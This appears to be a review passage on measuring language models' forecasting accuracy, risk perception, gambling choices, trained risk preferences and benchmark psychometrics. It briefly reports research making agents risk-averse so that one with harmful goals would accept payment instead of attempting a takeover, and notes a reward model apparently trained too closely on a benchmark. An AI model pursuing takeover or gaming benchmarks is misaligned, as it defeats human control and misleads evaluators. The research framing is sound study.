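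Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90 percent instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as always saying 50 percent.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The leading models had already passed the typical member of the public. By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters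 on ForecastBench* reports no statistically detectable difference between superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI (p = .41). Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company whose business depends on superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on entirely different questions, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one was likely to outscore them by luck. The old baseline is a weakness, because the result depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Luck is a less convincing explanation, because systems from several developers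 reached the same level.

Results on questions from prediction platforms are harder to interpret because forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. Most would have scored better by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored close to the price, so they may have performed equally well partly because they were equally good at using it.

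These results also describe whole systems. Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its results are good evidence of how accurate AI forecasting has become, but poor evidence of how any one model weighs uncertainty. When a system is tested on past events, its searches can also return the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that narrowly beat the superforecasters' median, 0.108 to 0.111, on questions that had already been resolved. Its developers found such leaks in 1.65 percent of search results.

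Models can also differ much more in coherence than in accuracy. In the stock experiment, the Brier scores of the 15 models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while their incoherence varied by a factor of about 100. The more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation .91). Stock returns are so unpredictable that even a much better forecaster gets only a slightly better Brier score, so a coherence test can separate models that a Brier score barely distinguishes.

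### Ratings of risk

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the psychometric approach to risk perception in 1978. Participants rate hazards on qualities such as whether people are exposed voluntarily and whether death would be immediate. *Operational Research* (2023) describes the two main factors behind the ratings. Dread risk covers lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable or slow to take effect. These factors help explain why the public's view of a hazard often differs from an expert's or an actuary's.

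Research on language models has mostly examined how large they judge a risk to be, with little attention to dread and unfamiliarity. Models seem to rate risks higher than the public does. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they rated moral and health risks far higher than people did. This comparison can't show whether the models or the people were closer to the truth, because it doesn't include a measure of the actual danger.

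*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave consistently lower risk ratings than senior cybersecurity specialists across 18 questions, though the ratings followed the same general trends. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models underestimate risk, because the specialists' ratings are also judgements, and people who deal with attacks for a living might overestimate it.

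*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected numerical estimates instead of ratings. A panel of simulated experts gave probabilities within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. So whether a model resembles experts can depend on the kind of number requested. To check coherence, the study also had both groups estimate how much AI would help attackers with tasks of increasing difficulty. These estimates should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but the simulated experts broke this rule more often than the human experts. However, the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them, just as seeing all the questions at once made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts coherent.

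The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found the same pattern when 241 models estimated that risk. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas human experts have given answers from 0 to 100 percent. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates. Nobody can yet check them, and the models' agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is right, because the models are not independent judges.

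Researchers who test whether a model resembles people also need to specify which people, since groups disagree in systematic ways. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, so a model that matched one group would misrepresent the other.

The human data for a fuller comparison already exist. Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected people's ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to nuclear energy, on overall risk and nine qualities, including dread and familiarity. A researcher could have models rate the same list, with the usual controls for response bias, to test whether their ratings of overall risk depend on dread as people's do. For hazards with good records, the researcher could also compare the ratings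 with annual deaths. A model whose ratings tracked deaths more closely than the public's do would be more useful for assessing danger but less useful for estimating public opinion.

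## Experiments on risk taking

A model's accuracy about probabilities is a poor guide to how much risk it will accept, since two people who agree on the odds of a gamble can still disagree about whether to take it. Researchers measure risk taking by offering the model gambles, and they usually interpret its choices with one of three theories.

### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

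The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 50 percent chance of paying $100 and a 50 percent chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $50. Someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value is risk-neutral.

Many people would rather have a sure $40 than that gamble. Expected utility theory accounts for this by assuming that people maximise average utility instead of average money, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. One common formula assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

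U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

Here x is the payoff and r is the person's risk aversion. A person avoids risk if r is positive, is risk neutral if r is zero, and seeks risk if r is negative. If r is .5, the utility of $100 is 20, so a 50 percent chance of winning $100 has an expected utility of 10, the same as a sure $25. This person should accept any sure payment above $25 instead of the gamble, and economists call the $25 the gamble's certainty equivalent.

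Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 because people's choices break the rules of expected utility in regular ways. The theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and replaces each probability with a decision weight. The version they published in 1992 uses these functions:

v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

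An α below 1 makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before, and λ is how much more heavily losses count than gains. A γ below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Tversky and Kahneman used people's choices to estimate an α of .88, a λ of 2.25 and, for gains, a γ of .61.

Consider a choice between a 5 percent chance of $100 and a sure $5. Both have an expected value of $5, so a risk-neutral person would not mind which they got, and anyone with a positive r would take the sure $5. In prospect theory, the weight of a 5 percent chance is:

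.05^.61 / (.05^.61 + .95^.61)^(1/.61) = .161 / 1.222 = .132

The value of $100 is 100^.88, or 57.5, so the gamble is worth .132 × 57.5 = 7.6. The sure $5 is worth 5^.88, or 4.1, so the person takes the gamble and would want about $10 for certain to give it up.

The weights have the opposite effect on large probabilities. An 80 percent chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200, but its weight is only .61, so the person prefers a sure $3,000. With losses, both preferences reverse. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, use these gambles to illustrate what psychologists call the fourfold pattern:

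| | Low probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5 | Prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Losses | Prefers losing $5 to a 5% chance of losing $100 | Prefers an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to losing $3,000 |

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The three pairs of options resemble classic problems but have new numbers to make memorised answers less useful.

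| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same odds. The team presented the options in both orders and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

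The team then correlated each model's choices with those of the people and of an imaginary player who always maximises expected payoff. The best-known reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated with this player at .86 to 1. Their conversational counterparts and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below .50. None of these seven models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with human choices was Claude Haiku's, at .42. People's correlation with the payoff maximiser was only .14. However, the team had chosen pairs of gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary gambles.

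Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first, while conversational models often changed theirs. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. Changing the opening words of the prompt did not remove the division between the two kinds of model.

Ge and colleagues found conversational models much more sensitive than people to whether the amounts were gains or losses, but this framing result is harder to interpret. In the disease problem, the two versions describe the same outcomes, but winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, so there is no reason to expect a person to have the same attitude to risk in both. The team's consistency score is also higher for respondents whose preferred option flips between gains and losses. Someone who takes the sure $3,500 and then gambles to avoid a sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect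 score, while someone who plays safe both times gets zero. A group of people who split evenly on every question would also get a perfect score. People's apparent resistance to framing may therefore come from the scoring.

Replacing the odds with a list of past payoffs made all seven of these models less like the payoff maximiser and more like people. The change was moderate in the reasoning models and dramatic in the conversational ones. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also changed a great deal. Many models did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, so the change was not simply due to the lists being too long. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected payoff when they saw past payoffs instead of the odds.

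Showing people a list of payoffs instead of the odds can also change the problem. In the first pair, the stated odds give averages 36 cents apart, but the averages of two lists of 20 payoffs would typically differ by about $12 through chance alone. This may have made the better option easier for people to spot, so the particular payoffs listed may explain part of the difference between the results for odds and lists.

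Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to maximising expected payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less, which is surprising if these models are weak at arithmetic. The prompt's wording may be the cause. It asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that followed this order would choose before calculating. In Jhang's experiments, models that wrote out the arithmetic before answering made almost no errors on a task that arithmetic could solve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two orders separately.

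### Why training in mathematics might matter

The team used open models to compare versions that differ mainly in their later training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. Larger models were usually closer to the payoff maximiser than smaller ones, but Qwen3-30B's reasoning version came closer than the much better-known Gemini 2.5 Flash.

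Six of the 20 models were intermediate versions of Olmo, saved after successive stages of training. When the prompt stated the odds, the reasoning versions already maximised expected payoff after the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers. Later stages, which trained the model on preferences between answers and with rewards for correct ones, had no systematic effect. The team concludes that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

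Olmo's conversational version complicates this conclusion. Its developers built it from the 7B reasoning version as it stood after that first stage, so it had the same training and lost the behaviour afterwards. The behaviour may depend on whether a model still writes out its working when it answers. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same gambles with its reasoning switched on and off.

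Either explanation is consistent with Kraishan's finding that longer reasoning did not change anchoring and other biases. Multiplying 80 percent by $5,000 gives $4,000, which is more than $3,500, but a marketing manager can't use a similar calculation to decide what share of a budget to spend on a new service.

Maximising expected payoff makes sense for small, frequent gambles, because gains and losses average out, but it is not always the right answer. Someone who needs $3,500 for rent this month has a good reason to take the sure payment, and an adviser who always recommended the option with the higher expected payoff would serve them badly.

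### Fitting utility functions to models

A theory of choice has parameters that researchers can estimate from a respondent's decisions. Because choices vary, they usually assume that the probability of taking the risky option rises with its advantage in utility:

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(risky) − U(safe))))

The parameter β measures the respondent's decisiveness. When β is zero, the respondent chooses at random, and when it is high, the respondent almost always chooses the option with the higher utility.

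Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which decisiveness could differ between gains and losses. When the odds were stated, people had an α of .87 and a γ of .79, and most of the well-known models had similar values. The main difference was in decisiveness, which was very high in the reasoning models, while people's choices between losses were close to random.

These estimates are unstable. When the team fitted the standard version of the theory to the same human choices, α fell to .04 and γ to .13. GPT-5.1 received an α of .87, which suggests mild caution, but this lies outside its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which suggests risk seeking. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine four parameters. Very different values predict the same choices, so the choices are better evidence than the parameters.

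In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) first checked whether any utility function described a model's choices. They generated random pairs of gambles, tried many functions on six small models, and measured how often the best one predicted new choices, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 70% |
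| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | reasoning | 60% |

The reasoning model was the least predictable here, whereas the reasoning models tested by Ge and colleagues followed simple formulas almost perfectly. One likely reason is that some of these random pairs had equal expected values. If a model only maximises expected payoff, both options in such a pair are equally good, so its choices can look arbitrary. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models often got stuck while reasoning and never answered.

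In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve conversational models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies). All twelve were risk-averse, but their estimated risk aversion differed by a factor of nearly four. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. According to the fitted formula, Qwen3 8B would usually choose the second and Ministral 3 8B the first.

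The models ranked investments consistently and rejected any that was worse in both respects. They were less consistent about how strongly they preferred one option to another. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the others changed the relative odds of choosing the original two. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out this preference by asking every question in both orders. A business that uses such a model can mostly rely on its choices when one option is much better by the model's own standard, but not when two options are close.

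Fitted parameters also help to test whether a model answers as particular people would. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used gambles from transport surveys of 1,307 people in four cities. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and had the models answer as that person. The table gives the average CRRA parameter r.

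| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Sydney gambles offered an equal chance of winning $20 or 50 cents. At these averages, it is worth $7.33 to the participants, $5.60 to o1-mini and $1.72 to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was more cautious than people in every city, and so was o1-mini, except in Hong Kong. The prompt told both models to compare expected values, which should have pushed r towards zero, so the prompt can't easily explain GPT-4o's caution. Using Chinese prompts for Hong Kong and Nanjing made the predictions worse. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

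### Changing a model's appetite for risk

Zhu and colleagues used a model's choices between gambles to measure its preferences and then to change them. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Gemma 2 9B chose between two gambles, a random new gamble replaced the rejected one, and this continued for 3,000 choices. Gambles the model prefers are replaced less often, so the chosen gambles cluster in the parts of the triangle it prefers.

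The team then steered the model with a direction built from the activations that best predicted these preferences. Adding the direction made the model choose the risky option more often in the four gambles of the fourfold pattern, and subtracting it made the model do so less often. A direction derived from words about risk and safety had little effect on these choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found much the same with descriptions of a risk taker.

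The direction built from Gemma's preferences also changed how risky the model rated events such as cheating on an exam. However, the team chose the most effective layer of the network separately for each task, layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings, so a single intervention may not control both.

Further training can set a preference more precisely. Wang and colleagues chose a target utility function, used it to label the better option in pairs of gambles, and trained each of their six models to prefer that option. The trained models chose the option with the higher target utility in 85 to 98 percent of new pairs, depending on the model and the function. Putting up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt instead did not bring the models' choices closer to the target function.

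Some researchers want to make AI agents risk-averse for safety reasons, because a strongly risk-averse agent with harmful goals might accept a small, certain payment for cooperating with people rather than gamble on a takeover. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train four open models to a set level of caution. An agent with the intended level of caution takes a sure $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100, because it values the gamble at about $38, but prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. The team described this attitude in first-person statements and trained the models to behave as if the statements were always in the prompt.

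The test for this kind of training is whether the preference survives a change of format, and in two Qwen models it largely did. They made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time when the decision took a different form, for example with words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. In two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma became too cautious on every question close to the intended tipping point. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which they had not been trained to have.

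### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Developers train chatbots to be harmless, helpful and honest, which could also make them more cautious in general. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this on a version of Mistral 7B that had received little such training. They trained one copy for each quality on about 60 examples, holding back a quarter for testing, and another copy on all the examples together. Each model then decided 100 times how much of $10 to invest in an asset that was equally likely to double in value or become worthless.

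| Training | Average investment |
|---|---|
| None | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | $4.98 |
| All three | $1.82 |

The model trained on all three qualities invested the least even when the prompt told it to love risk. In a more realistic test, the researchers asked models to divide money between American shares and government bonds. Given figures from recessions, the untrained model put 43 percent into shares, and the model trained on all three qualities put in 4 percent.

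The experiment provides direct evidence that a little training on unrelated conversations can change a model's financial choices, but weaker evidence that the values in those conversations caused the change. The model trained for harmlessness invested exactly $5 all 100 times, which looks more like a stock answer than a considered dislike of risk. Comparing it with a copy trained on the same number of neutral conversations would show how much of the change comes from small-scale training of any kind. The gamble also measures risk preference imprecisely. Its expected value is the same whatever the model invests, so a risk-neutral investor could pick any amount.

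Ordinary instruction tuning seems to have a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues gave their models a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk, in which scores near 25 count as average. Instruction tuning lowered Llama's score from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen's from 26.9 to 22.7. Both changes are towards caution, but all four scores still count as average. Similarly, training the Olmo models on preferences between answers did not systematically change how they gambled.

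### Questionnaires, cards and balloons

Psychologists also measure risk taking without asking people to choose between two simple gambles. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) asks people how likely they are to do things such as move to a new city, lend someone a month's salary or cheat on an exam. Its five domains are ethics, health and safety, recreation, finance and social life. Respondents can also rate how risky each activity seems, which helps researchers tell whether people take risks because they enjoy danger or because they don't notice it.

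Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the Columbia Card Task, a card game in which players know how many of the 32 cards carry a penalty. They also used the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which players pump up balloons to earn money and lose what they earned on a balloon if it bursts. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. The team used a variant suited to language models, in which the player states the number of pumps in advance.

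A high number of pumps need not mean a taste for risk. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst at any of eight pumps. A player who plans k pumps keeps the money with probability 1 − k/8, so the expected reward is k(1 − k/8). Two pumps earn 1.5 units on average, and four earn the maximum of 2. A model that moves from two pumps to four may have become more willing to take risks, or it may have calculated the expected reward. Players who do not know the odds must also learn them from experience. In *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tasks adapted for language models, three types of balloon start with burst probabilities of 1/128, 1/32 and 1/8. The adaptation labels each type with a letter and shuffles the labels, because a model might favour a particular letter.

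Other gambling tasks have similar ambiguities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reliably bet on the more likely of two outcomes, but staked about the same share of its money at odds of 6 to 4 as at 9 to 1. A cautious person would normally stake more at the better odds. But someone maximising expected payoff would stake as much as possible in both cases, so an unchanging bet is not necessarily a mistake.

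### Whether models have stable risk profiles

In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave DOSPERT to twelve models and concluded that models have relatively stable and distinctive attitudes to risk. Six of the models took the test five times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's total score varied only from 54.8 to 55.6 percent of the maximum, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 58 to 64 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious of the twelve, at 38.4 percent.

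Five runs with the same prompt can rule out only large random variation. They don't show whether a model would keep its profile if the wording or the order of the options changed. A higher rating on DOSPERT always counts towards risk taking, so a model that favours high numbers appears more willing to take risks, and Meyer and colleagues found that response bias was larger on risk instruments than on personality questionnaires. Response bias can't fully explain the results, however. The models clearly responded to the content of the items, since Llama scored 80 percent on finance and only 26 percent on ethics, where the lowest possible score is 20 percent.

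Later results support a weaker claim. In the investment experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, the ranking of 30 models when they had $10 to invest correlated at about .74 with their ranking when they had $500. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models and 100 people on three tasks, including steering a drone in uncertain wind and managing investments, and reports that some models had consistent attitudes to risk. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models played fewer hands of poker as the cost of entering a hand rose, but some cut back in general while others mainly raised less often.

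The evidence against a general risk profile comes from experiments that changed the format or the domain more sharply. Conversational models gambled differently when they were given a list of payoffs instead of the odds. Wang and colleagues found reasoning models very volatile on DOSPERT. When the team trained models to seek risk in lotteries, their DOSPERT scores rose for finance but changed much less in the other domains. Kocielnik and colleagues also changed how a model described itself without changing how it played. A model may therefore handle one kind of decision consistently without having a general appetite for risk.

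People show some of the same inconsistency. In a study of 1,507 people, Frey and colleagues (2017) found that questionnaires about risk agreed fairly well with one another, but gambling tasks agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with other gambling tasks. Questionnaire scores were also more stable than gambling task results when some participants repeated the measures six months later. A mismatch between a model's DOSPERT score and its card choices is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a disposition people have. However, because measures can disagree this way, someone who wants to know how a model will invest should test it on investments, in several formats, rather than infer the answer from a balloon task.

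## Test theory applied to benchmark results

Researchers can use the statistics of psychological testing without giving a model any questions from human tests. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so every question counts the same, even if all models can answer it, none can, or the answer key is wrong. Item response theory instead uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to estimate how able each model is and how useful each question is.

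### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a respondent answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the respondent has a 50 percent chance of success. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability.

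If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 1 passes it 82 percent of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = .82, and a model at θ = −1 passes it 18 percent of the time. If a were only 0.5, the two models would pass 62 and 38 percent of the time, so the item would distinguish between them much less well.

Psychometricians measure an item's usefulness by its information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

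The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. The table shows how many copies of the example item would be needed for a standard error of 0.3, if every copy were a separate question.

| Ability (θ) | Chance of success | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 34 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 110 |

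An item gives the most information about a model's ability when that ability equals the item's difficulty, because the result is then hardest to predict. A strong model almost always passes an easy item, so another pass adds little information. Information also rises with the square of the item's discrimination, a. When ability equals difficulty, an item with a = 1.5 therefore gives as much information as nine items of the same difficulty with a = 0.5.

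### Choosing questions for each model

In an adaptive test, a program chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow models during pretraining, when a model can go from guessing to competence and no fixed set of questions suits it throughout. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. The test then has four steps:

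1. Every model gets the same first question.
2. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
3. The program picks the unused question with the most information at that ability, which is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches a set number of questions.

The team tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six models. They compared the adaptive method with randomly chosen questions, scored either by percentage correct or by estimated ability. They assessed validity by the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. They also measured how much scores fluctuated during training by dividing a score's total movement by its net change, so a score that only rose would get about 1. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

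| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | 50 | 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random ones. With 50 or more questions, scoring by ability produced most of the gain in validity, and choosing questions adaptively produced most of the reduction in fluctuation. The adaptive method also selected fewer faulty questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because such questions tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

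The validity result is narrow because the paired benchmarks were similar tests, such as two sets of questions on knowledge and reasoning. Agreement between them is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability, and it doesn't show that either benchmark predicts how useful a model will be.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models, using data from more than 3,000 of them. Their method, ATLAS, gives a model at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit or when it reaches 500 questions. With a limit of 0.1, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole benchmark by 0.157 on average.

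This is a large saving, but the estimates were less precise than the stopping rule implies. If the standard errors of 0.1 were accurate, the estimates should have differed from the full-benchmark estimates by about 0.08 on average. The average difference was close to that on two other benchmarks (0.064 and 0.084) but about twice that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The full-benchmark estimates came from a different estimation method, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone who shortens a benchmark this way should therefore check some models on the full version instead of relying on the calculated error.

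Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23 to 31 percent of them by more than ten places, depending on the benchmark. Ten places is a small shift among more than 3,000 models, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ability and accuracy correlated at .99. A better argument for ability scores is that they agree more closely across related tests. Rankings on GSM8K and on an elementary maths test correlated at .74 when Li and colleagues used ability, and at .50 when they used accuracy. For two chemistry tests, the correlations were .90 with ability and .44 with accuracy.

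Ability scores depend on which questions a model answers correctly. Li and colleagues describe two language models that each answered 83.3 percent of WinoGrande correctly but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on harder questions. In the two-parameter model, if two language models answer the same questions, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. The harder questions counted for more here because they also discriminated better. ATLAS uses a three-parameter model that allows for guessing, so a correct answer earns less credit if the question is far too hard for the language model.

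### Finding faulty questions

The same statistics can expose errors in a benchmark. On a sound question, abler models are more likely to agree with the answer key, but if the key is wrong, they are less likely to. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this difference to audit 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They used a four-parameter model:

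P(agrees with key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak language model agrees with the answer key, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted the item response model to each question twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, agreement with the key falls as ability rises, and the question is suspect.

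This method flagged 874 questions, of which 81 percent had a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of the questions it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear answer, 95 percent had a wrong key. A much simpler method, which looks for questions where the ten best models' answers differ from the key, reached 91.5 percent, so most of the signal comes from strong models' answers not matching the key.

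Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand, but the percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' judgements about the right answer. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct answer key and then wrongly confirm that it is an error. The method therefore works well for choosing questions for human experts to check, but poorly for deleting questions automatically.

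Some of the errors came from rules that benchmark developers used to generate labels. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer was that women are expected to lead meetings. Others came from older benchmarks whose questions developers had reused without checking.

The audit can also reveal suspicious models. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the incorrect answer keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. A model that has learned the subject should not favor wrong answers, so the higher rate suggests contamination or training aimed too closely at the benchmark, though the answers alone cannot show which.

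### Many benchmarks on one scale

Models released years apart often have no useful benchmark in common, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

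expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can be compared if a third model was tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2. An old model scores 50 percent on the easier one, a new model scores 50 percent on the harder one, and a third model scores 88 percent on the easier and 12 percent on the harder. By the formula, the third model's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and 10 points below that of the harder one, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. A model that scores 50 percent has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one.

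Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but to go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the scale for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is informative over a narrower range.

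*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It compared the capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is useful evidence of validity because the time horizons were not used to estimate capability. However, newer models tend to score higher on both measures, so the two would correlate even if they measured somewhat different things.

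The size of a gap on the index is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Epoch AI states that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as IQ intervals do. A different assumed curve relating capability to scores might stretch the top of the scale without changing any model's rank. A steady trend could then look like an acceleration, so claims about the speed of progress need support from other measures.

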